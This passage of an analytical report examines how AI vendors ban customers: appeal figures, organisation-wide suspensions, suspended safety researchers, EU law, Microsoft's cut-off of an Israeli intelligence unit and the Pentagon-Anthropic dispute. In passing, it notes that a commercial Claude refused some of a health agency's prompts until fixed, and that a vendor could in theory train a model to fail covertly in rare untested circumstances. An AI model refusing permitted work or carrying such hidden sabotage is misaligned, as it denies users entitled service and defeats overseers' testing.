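| Test for closing an account over a breach | Anthropic believes the customer broke the terms | Anthropic believes the customer "materially" broke them | OpenAI determines that the customer broke them | The same, "acting reasonably and objectively" |
| Advance notice | None promised | None promised | None promised | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions |
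| Refund after a breach | None | None | None unless the law requires it | Not specified |
| Where to take a dispute | Courts in San Francisco | Irish or local courts | Mostly private arbitration | Local courts |

OpenAI gives Europeans advance notice before cutting off their access so that they can export their data. It makes exceptions where notice would be inappropriate or illegal, or where continued access would cause damage. The last exception is important because someone building malware could use the notice period to finish it.

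Both companies also send warnings, which give the customer notice before they lose anything. For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on the amount of violating activity across the whole account. A developer with thousands of users may therefore get a warning about someone they have never dealt with, and will need more detail to identify that person.

### Why vendors withhold reasons

In *Transparency & Content Moderation*, OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons", but on its help page it tells users to look for the reason in the notification they received. In its European terms, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to explain why it has removed something a user posted, unless an explanation could break the law, compromise an investigation, weaken the service's defences or cause harm.

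Explaining why an account was banned can help evaders. A spammer who learns that 50 near-identical messages triggered a ban will send 49 next time. If a vendor linked an account to a criminal group through an email address, telling the user so would prompt the whole group to change addresses.

This is a good reason to conceal how the vendor detected the misuse, but a much weaker reason to conceal what the customer allegedly did. The vendor can usually name the rule, the date and the conversation without revealing its thresholds or the signals it relied on. A penetration tester could then reply with a contract from the system's owner. If the vendor cites only "a violation of our policies", the tester has to guess which of several hundred conversations to defend.

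Secrecy is also least effective against the evaders with the most resources. Anyone running 20,000 accounts can vary their behaviour and see which accounts survive, while an honest customer with one account can't test the rules this way.

Sometimes the conversation itself has to stay secret, for example during a police investigation. The vendor could then let an independent reviewer examine the evidence. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national-security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, challenges secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. Such a review would be far too expensive for most bans, but it might be worth the cost when the banned customer is a hospital or a large employer.

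### Who reviews an appeal

To appeal to Anthropic, a customer logs in with the banned account and fills out a form. The company warns that its replies are slower than normal. OpenAI takes appeals through its support team. In the EU, users reach that team by AI chat or telephone, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Neither company's consumer terms set a deadline for deciding an appeal or promise that a person will decide it.

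Human review is much more practical for appeals than for bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours, or six months of work for roughly 65 full-time staff. That is a substantial team, but a large vendor could afford it. Tired reviewers can approve a machine's decisions without scrutiny, so the vendor should also check a sample of rejected appeals.

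### Data and money

Individual customers whom Anthropic has banned can still log in to export their data or delete their account, though the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. The restriction makes sense, since an export could return malware to a criminal. Anthropic's help page describes the export only for individual plans. The contract gives customers less protection, since under it Anthropic may delete their data once it ends their access.

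Neither version of Anthropic's terms gives a refund to a subscriber who loses access for breaking them. The cost of a ban therefore depends on when the customer last paid. Someone who has just paid for a year loses nearly all of that money, while someone on the last day of a monthly plan loses almost nothing for the same violation. Refunding the unused part of the subscription would be fairer. The vendor could reasonably make an exception for fraud, because the refund might pay for the next fraudulent account.

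Under its general terms, Anthropic partially refunds a subscription bought on its website if it ends the subscription for a reason other than a violation. A customer it banned by mistake could argue that this covers them, but would first have to convince the company that the ban was a mistake.

The Tesla owner who kept paying $99 a month during his five-day suspension spent about $16 on a feature he could not use. That is hard to object to if he knew the rules and ignored the road. But InsideEVs reports that Tesla gives no partial refunds for any interruption, including those caused by software faults or camera calibration errors. Drivers wrongly flagged by the camera also pay for the days they lose. Tesla knows when each suspension begins and ends, so it could easily pause the charge or credit drivers after a mistake.

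### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The percentages in the table come from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
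| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold.

Anthropic's 0.37% reversal rate is not a reliable measure of how many of its bans were wrong. Wrongly banned people are especially unlikely to appeal if they had a free account and can use another chatbot. Reviewers may reject good appeals, and may also restore the accounts of people who broke the rules but deserve a second chance. Some of the reversals probably concern bans from the previous period.

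The number of reversals alone gives little information about how many bans were wrongful. If every reversal corrects a mistake, a share a of wrongly banned users appeal, and a share c of those appeals succeed, then 42,000 reversals imply 42,000/(ac) wrongful bans.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal (a) | Their appeals that succeed (c) | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 58,000 | 0.5% |
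| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.7 million | 15% |

All three cases fit the published figures. The 10.6% success rate is no better as an estimate, because people who appeal are not typical of people who are banned. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban. Anthropic could learn much more by having staff review a random sample of unappealed bans.

Anthropic has not explained the jump in bans. In its report for early 2025, it cited only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for bans, and in the next report it added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. But the broader wording already applied to late 2025, when there were only 1.45 million bans, so it can't explain the rise by itself. Anthropic may have begun to enforce these rules more strictly, its detectors may have become more sensitive, or it may have faced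 far more automated sign-ups, which would add millions of bans without affecting many real people.

Appeals may have succeeded more often because the company banned more innocent people, or because its reviewers became more careful or more generous. At the previous success rate, about 13,000 appeals would have succeeded instead of 42,000. One faulty detector that banned tens of thousands of legitimate users before anyone noticed could account for most of the difference.

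Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, country or type of customer. Readers cannot separate suspected criminals from people who registered in the wrong country, or tell whether banning a company with 60 employees counts once or 60 times. Anthropic also does not report how long appeals take, so an appeal that restores an account after two months counts as a success just like one that restores it the same day.

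Even so, Anthropic has published more than its competitors. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, such as 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. It has no table of bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's, according to No AI Lockout, an anonymous site that tracks such data. OpenAI reports on complaints in the EU, but only for certain services, and it cautions against comparing those reports with other companies'. No other major AI vendor seems to publish a comparable worldwide series, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's rate of successful appeals is unusually high or low.

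### When a whole organisation loses access

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, and more than 60 of its staff lost access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo received a vague email about a policy violation and could appeal only through a web form. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained publicly that the company did not have the "faintest idea" which rule it had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours and said the ban had been a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the mistake to automated safeguards.

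Molina's post attracted a lot of attention, and it is unclear whether Belo would have got its accounts back so quickly without that attention. A customer with fewer followers may wait longer. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, posted by an employee of an agricultural technology company under the name alpinisme, describes about 70 colleagues waking up to suspension emails. Each email seemed to concern one person, so the employee first searched their own recent activity for a cause. The staff wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had triggered the ban. A day and a half later they still had no reply. The company's separate API account kept working and was billed for renewal, but the administrators could not check its usage because Anthropic had barred their email addresses.

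This account comes from one anonymous author, and the company may have done something the author did not know about. The billing problem is worrying either way. A vendor that locks out the administrators locks out the people best placed to find and stop the employee responsible.

Punishing everyone for one person's conduct is especially risky for large organisations. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance of being falsely accused in a given year, and one accusation suspends the whole organisation. The chance of a wrongful suspension that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of employees. This is about 6% for a company of 60 and 63% for a company of 1,000. A disgruntled employee could also cause a suspension on purpose.

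Banning an entire organisation is reasonable if it is a front for criminals or its managers are directing the misuse. In other cases, the vendor should suspend the individual, send the evidence to an administrator and set a deadline for a reply. Anthropic's help page now distinguishes between a person's account and an organisation on hold. A member in good standing can see which organisation Anthropic has paused and request a review.

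An organisation is unlikely to recover its losses from a service suspension. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, exclude liability for any resulting loss of data or profits. Commenters on the Belo case recommended keeping a second AI provider ready, which is sensible, but staff would still have to rebuild their integrations and would be without their old conversations.

### People in the wrong place

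Anthropic also bans people for creating an account from an unsupported location. Some are deliberately evading the restriction, but others may be travelling or have signed up without checking which countries are supported. Their location is weak evidence of whether they would misuse the model.

A permanent ban is a harsh penalty for a traveller. The vendor could pause the account until the customer returns to a supported country or proves where they live, and let them export their data in the meantime. Where the law forbids service, the vendor has to refuse it, but it can still tell the customer that their location is the reason. This reveals almost nothing, since the list of supported countries is public.

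### Safety researchers

Researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to make it do what it should refuse to do, so a successful test looks like misuse to an automated detector. The vendors' verification programmes for security professionals don't fully solve this, because they are mainly for people who use a model to test other systems rather than people who test the model itself.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. Without warning or justification, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether the generator plagiarised existing images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on payment cards and email addresses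 made it harder to open new accounts.

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in March 2024 and found evidence of an appeals process at only three (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Anthropic has since reported appeals for every period from the second half of 2024.

Fear of losing an account may also affect research that nobody has punished. In informal conversations, researchers told the team that they chose less sensitive problems, delayed their work or shared results only with close contacts. These people had all decided to do safety research anyway, so their accounts cannot show how many others were put off.

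Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any account it wrongly penalised. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

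Malicious users could also claim to be researchers, and the proposal offers two ways to deal with this. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance and give them access through its own API keys. That body would then be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend a suspicious account as usual, then decide through a transparent appeal whether the person had followed the rules. Anyone who had sold the exploit or attacked real users would get no protection.

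Advance vetting seems better than appeals for research that would trigger a detector every day, since even a fair appeal interrupts the work. But if the company chooses which organizations to trust, it may leave out its critics. Appeals are more open to independent researchers, but they work well only if they are quick.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. A researcher who embarrasses a company has good reason to want someone else to judge whether they acted in good faith, but at that time Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over that decision.

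In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Organisations that adopt it recognise good-faith research as authorised and agree not to take legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work, and can show their participation with a banner on their HackerOne profile, CyberScoop reported. A company can still stop a research project without going to court, so a later proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, again asks for protection from punitive bans as well as lawsuits.

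### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires several parts of a fair procedure. Which parts apply depends on how the law classifies the service, and AI chatbots do not fit neatly into its categories.

| Duty | Services that owe it |
|---|---|
| Explain restrictions in the terms, and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately | Online intermediaries in general |
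| Give specific reasons for suspending an account over material the user provided | Hosting services, which store users' material |
| Offer a free complaints process for six months, with decisions that are not purely automated, and engage with out-of-court dispute bodies | Online platforms, which also spread users' material to the public, except small companies |
| Assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights, and undergo independent audits | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once the European Commission has designated them |

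The DSA requires a hosting service to tell the user which facts and rule it based its decision on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. There is an exception for bulk commercial spam, but no general exception for explanations that might help evaders. However, the reasons only have to be as specific as is reasonably possible under the circumstances.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, more than four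 times the threshold for designation.

The designation does not itself create a duty to handle banned users' complaints or engage with outside dispute bodies. Those duties apply to platforms, and a search engine does not become a platform by being large. OpenAI does accept that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under these rules. The rules most plausibly cover the parts of its service where users publish things, such as its store of customised chatbots and its developer forum.

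The rules are harder to apply to private chats. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. A private conversation does not reach the public, so the platform duties probably do not cover a ban over one. A banned user could still argue that OpenAI hosts the conversation because it stores the chat history, and therefore owes them reasons.

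Anthropic is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It accepts that the DSA covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others. On its help page, it reported that its EU users were well below the 45 million threshold for the six months to October 2025. That exempts it from the audits and risk assessments, but the duty to give reasons does not depend on the threshold.

Even users with a right to outside review may struggle to find a reviewer. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, hears disputes about accounts suspended in the previous six months. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services it covers, all of them social media and none an AI chatbot. Decisions by such bodies are not binding, and Dawn reported that the centre has criticised platforms, especially YouTube, for failing to cooperate.

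The new duties may help indirectly. Slaughter and May point out that OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether wrongful bans are among them. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data about such risks, and might eventually use it to estimate an error rate for bans, which OpenAI has not published.

### Contracts and courts elsewhere

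Outside the EU, a banned customer usually has to rely on the contract. Under OpenAI's general terms, a single private arbitrator hears most disputes, usually by video. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and can still take an individual claim to a small-claims court. They cannot bring a class action. If a faulty detector banned 10,000 people who had each lost $20, hardly any would find it worthwhile to bring a claim alone.

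Anthropic's general terms contain no arbitration clause, but they send disputes to courts in San Francisco. They also cap the company's total liability at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. For someone in Nairobi or Jakarta, an appeal form is probably the only practical remedy.

European consumers can sue in their local courts. EU law also lets a court disregard a standard term that creates a significant and unfair imbalance at the consumer's expense, so a vendor may not be able to enforce every discretion its terms give it. OpenAI says in its European terms that UK residents may be able to claim for breach of contract if it violates those terms when acting against their account.

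Some customers can get money back more simply by using cooling-off rights. Anthropic lets European consumers cancel a new subscription within 14 days, and residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan within seven, though it may keep part of the fee for service already provided. Customers don't have to give a reason, so someone Anthropic bans in the first few days may be able to recover most of the fee without proving the ban was wrong.

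Businesses get much less protection. Under OpenAI's European terms, a business customer in Paris or Berlin has to bring its claim in San Francisco under California law. A company that depends on an AI model should therefore negotiate notice, a named contact and a deadline for appeals before it signs.

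## Cutting off governments and companies

A company that negotiates its contract well may get some warning before an AI vendor suspends its access. Institutions need this warning partly because many people who had nothing to do with the misuse depend on their systems. For example, patients suffer if a hospital loses the software that schedules its operations.

The vendor usually knows less about an institution than about an individual subscriber. It has often promised not to read the customer's data, and a government may run the product on classified networks that the vendor cannot see into. The contract may oblige the vendor to keep supplying the product for years. A government can also retaliate, for example by refusing to buy from the vendor again.

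### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations, and said that its standard terms prohibit such use. In May the company had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

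On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled some of the services it provided to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and internal messages, without opening any of the customer's files. They found support for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft probably needed those sources to establish the most important fact, that the stored data were intercepted calls, because billing records can show how much data a customer stores but not what the data are.

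Microsoft cut off only certain subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. No Azure for Apartheid, a group that had protested against the company's contracts, objected that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military was intact, according to TechYes. Microsoft's evidence concerned one unit, which is a reasonable ground for limiting the penalty to it. But a company that does not look at its customers' files is unlikely to find out whether other units are doing the same thing.

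Microsoft's decision to stop supplying some services probably came too late to interrupt the storage of the calls. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's first article, but Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of it, according to later Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the same reporting, intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to Amazon and Google about their human rights commitments and got no substantive reply. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

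Microsoft could have tried to freeze the stored data in August, but it had only a newspaper's allegations then, and freezing a foreign government's files might also have disrupted lawful work.

### Anthropic and the US defense department

The US government acted against Anthropic partly on the grounds that the company might cut off the Department of Defense, though Anthropic never did. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the department now also uses the name Department of War.

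The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history, most of which is undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

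Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it disagreed.

The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a lawful military tool. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The department was thus threatening to treat Anthropic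 either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the defense department and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis.

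### Control over an installed model

The government's account of what Anthropic could do to Claude changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, said in a declaration that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, mentioned only the risk in new versions.

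According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the system works as follows:

1. Anthropic supplies a model to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for use.
2. Once installed, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what users ask it.
3. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.
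4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after another round of tests.

*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the same thing in April. Much of the technical evidence came from the company's head of public-sector business. But the department knows its own networks and had good reason to contradict him if he was wrong. Instead, it told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

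The evidence applies only to national security systems. Anthropic can withdraw the ordinary hosted version of Claude very quickly, as it did with Fable 5 in June. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used a commercial version that refused some prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this.

Without access, Anthropic also cannot enforce its two restrictions technically or use its own records to check whether the department obeys them. If it learned of a violation some other way, it could object and refuse to supply the next model.

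That last power is important because a model that is never replaced falls behind. The appeals court made this point against Anthropic, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A vendor could in theory train a new model to fail in rare circumstances that testers might not think to try. But the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the department did not explain in its records why its own tests would be inadequate.

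### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit decided the other by two votes to one on 25 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
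|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | A 2018 act on supply chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
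| Less drastic measures | No sign that the department considered any | The secretary could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another vendor. She objected mainly to using a law against saboteurs to punish a supplier that had stated its terms openly.

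Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the 2018 act also required deception. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. That pressure seems the most serious consequence of the majority's reading, because if an openly stated limit can get a vendor labeled a security risk, vendors have a strong reason not to set any limits for government customers.

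On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, so the effects may reach well beyond military systems.

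### Exclusion by ownership

Anthropic has excluded customers without accusing them of anything. It already refused to serve certain countries, including China, but companies based there could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates.

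The company argued that governments in such places can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the companies want. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to help military projects or develop competing models. The rule can be applied without evidence from anyone's conversations, which helps when the feared misuse would happen out of sight. It also stops a well-funded firm from getting around a country ban just by registering an office in Singapore.

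But ownership is a crude sign of danger. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that uses Claude to translate invoices loses access because of ownership it cannot change, while a firm with 49% Chinese ownership may keep access even if it works closely with the Chinese military. Indirect ownership is also hard to judge. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. Multiplying the shares gives 36%, which is under the limit, yet the Chinese company can control the software firm through its majority stake in the holding company. US sanctions rules apply the ownership test separately at each step, so the software firm would count as covered.

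A company excluded in this way can usefully appeal only on the facts of its ownership, because good conduct does not exempt it. A vendor could soften the rule by letting such companies apply for a less capable model or for access under closer monitoring, but a government could still compel the companies to hand over data. The rule also did not keep out determined copiers, whom Anthropic was still accusing in 2026 of using fraudulent accounts.

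### Rivals and resellers

In June 2025 Windsurf, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, said Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting at the time that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of misuse. Customers could still use Claude in Windsurf by connecting their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI deal collapsed, and Cognition bought Windsurf in July. The tool then got its Claude models back.

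Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself that summer. It said OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in breach of terms that forbid customers from building competing products or training competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

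Anthropic could cite a written rule in the OpenAI case but not in the Windsurf case. However, a written rule may exist mainly to protect the vendor's business, as a ban on building competing products does. An outsider therefore has to ask whom the rule protects as well as whether the customer broke it.

The conditions for restoring access can also indicate why a vendor cut a customer off. Windsurf regained access to Claude models after its prospective owner changed, with no reported change in how it used them, which strongly suggests a commercial motive. If the vendor is enforcing a rule against misuse, it should restore access once the customer has stopped the misuse and given some assurance that it won't resume. Outsiders can also check whether the vendor treats similar customers alike, especially large customers and its own investors.

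The cost to the vendor is weaker evidence. An Anthropic executive estimated that the ownership rule would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which makes greed an unlikely explanation. But a company may give up revenue now to slow future competitors. Microsoft also had reasons for its decision besides its terms of service. The New Arab reports that a dozen Microsoft employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's work for Israel.

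A vendor is generally free to choose its customers, and a mixed motive does not make a decision wrong. Competition law sometimes restricts a dominant company's refusal to supply a rival, though such cases are hard to win. The greater danger is that vendors will describe commercial decisions as safety measures, which would give customers good reason to doubt genuine safety measures. Anthropic was fairly candid about its commercial motives for restricting Windsurf's access.

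### Partial withdrawal, notice and handover

Microsoft was able to cut off one unit's services because they ran on separate subscriptions. Vendors should therefore set up separate accounts for an institution's units before any misuse occurs.

If the vendor can only cut off everyone, it has to decide how much notice to give. Suppose the misuse does m units of harm a day, and innocent people suffer c units of harm for each day they are without the system. If the customer needs R days to install a replacement and gets n days' notice, the total harm is

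mn + c(R − n).

With R = 60, m = 2 and c = 5, an immediate cut-off does 300 units of harm and 60 days' notice does 120. If the misuse instead did 8 units of harm a day, an immediate cut-off would still do 300 units, but 60 days' notice would do 480. Under these assumptions, 30 days' notice as a compromise is never the best choice, because total harm either rises or falls steadily with each extra day of notice. Stopping the misusing unit at once and giving everyone else 60 days would avoid most of the harm in both cases.

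The formula assumes that each day without the system is equally harmful. But the first days may be the worst, because staff have not yet found a way to work without it. If so, even a week's warning could prevent a lot of damage.

The US government's break with Anthropic shows how much disruption a sudden withdrawal can cause, even when the customer orders it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the defense department sought an immediate halt instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels. Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours or days. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. Trade associations told the California court that contractors' work was in disarray and that they did not know what to do about products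 that already contained work done with Claude. The military gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests how long a large institution thinks it needs.

Besides time, a safe handover requires the customer to export its data and the instructions it has written for the model, then test those instructions on the replacement, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. If the model controls equipment, the provider and customer should agree on a safe state for the equipment during the change. The provider should keep supplying safety fixes for the old model until the customer has switched it off.

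Helping a customer move its data to another provider is a bad idea when it would let the misuse continue. If a customer has illegally intercepted calls, helping to move the recordings to another cloud only spares the customer an interruption. The vendor should stop the customer from analysing the data, take legal advice on whether to preserve the files as evidence, and help any unrelated users to leave.

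The two sides can also agree in advance on who may stop the system. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. The judge found no evidence that the company had otherwise sought a role in operational decisions. Even so, a commander would hardly have time to get a software company's permission during an attack.

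A better contract would name an official within the customer's organisation but outside the unit that uses the system, and list the events that require that official to suspend a use, such as evidence that the model is choosing targets without human approval. The vendor could demand a review and receive a written answer by a deadline, but could not interrupt an operation. This arrangement depends on the official being willing to stop colleagues, but it may achieve more than a prohibition that nobody checks when the vendor cannot monitor the system.

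### Guaranteed continuity or a veto

A government has a strong case for guaranteed continuity. Soldiers may die if a tool stops working during an operation, and the public can vote out a government but not a software company. Even the suspicion that a vendor might interfere can make a tool unusable. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the question alone "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

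The vendor's case is strongest where it knows something the customer does not. Anthropic has tested Claude more thoroughly than the military has, and it objected to autonomous weapons largely because it considered the model too unreliable. It objected to mass surveillance partly for the same reason, but also because of its view of what the law should allow, and a company has no special authority on that question. A company can still decline to take part in something it considers wrong, provided it declines early enough for the customer to go elsewhere. The defense department had several other vendors to choose from, which weakens its claim that Anthropic's refusal endangered the country.

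Much of the conflict disappears if the vendor can refuse only future supply. The vendor would state its limits before signing, guarantee that the installed version will keep working for a fixed period, and remain free to refuse renewals and later models. The customer could then plan around any refusal, and the vendor would not have to keep supporting a use it thinks is dangerous. Anthropic's arrangement with the department was already close to this, since the company could not interfere with an installed model and had offered to help with the transition.

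This compromise fails if the customer cannot accept ageing models or has only one possible supplier. The D.C. Circuit treated the vendor's influence over new versions as part of the risk, and on that view only a supplier that sets no conditions is fully acceptable. A government that wants that much certainty could train its own model or run an open-weight one, which no vendor can withdraw, though the system would probably be less capable.

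## Measuring whether withdrawal reduces misuse

When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit, it knew which subscriptions it had disabled but could not show that the surveillance had stopped. Similarly, vendors of AI models can count the accounts they close but know much less about what the people behind those accounts do next. An assessor needs to know whether there is less misuse than there would have been without the programme, and cannot tell that from the number of bans.

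### Why the number of bans misleads

Suppose 2,000 people misuse a service, each with one account. The vendor catches and bans 800 of them (40%), along with 200 legitimate users. Each of the four changes in the table would raise the total from 1,000 bans to 1,800.

| What changes | Bans | Misusers never caught | Legitimate users banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Twice as many people misuse the service | 1,800 | 2,400 | 200 |
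| The vendor catches 80% of misusers | 1,800 | 400 | 200 |
| The vendor accepts weaker evidence | 1,800 | 1,100 | 900 |
| Every misuser it bans registers again and gets a second ban | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 |

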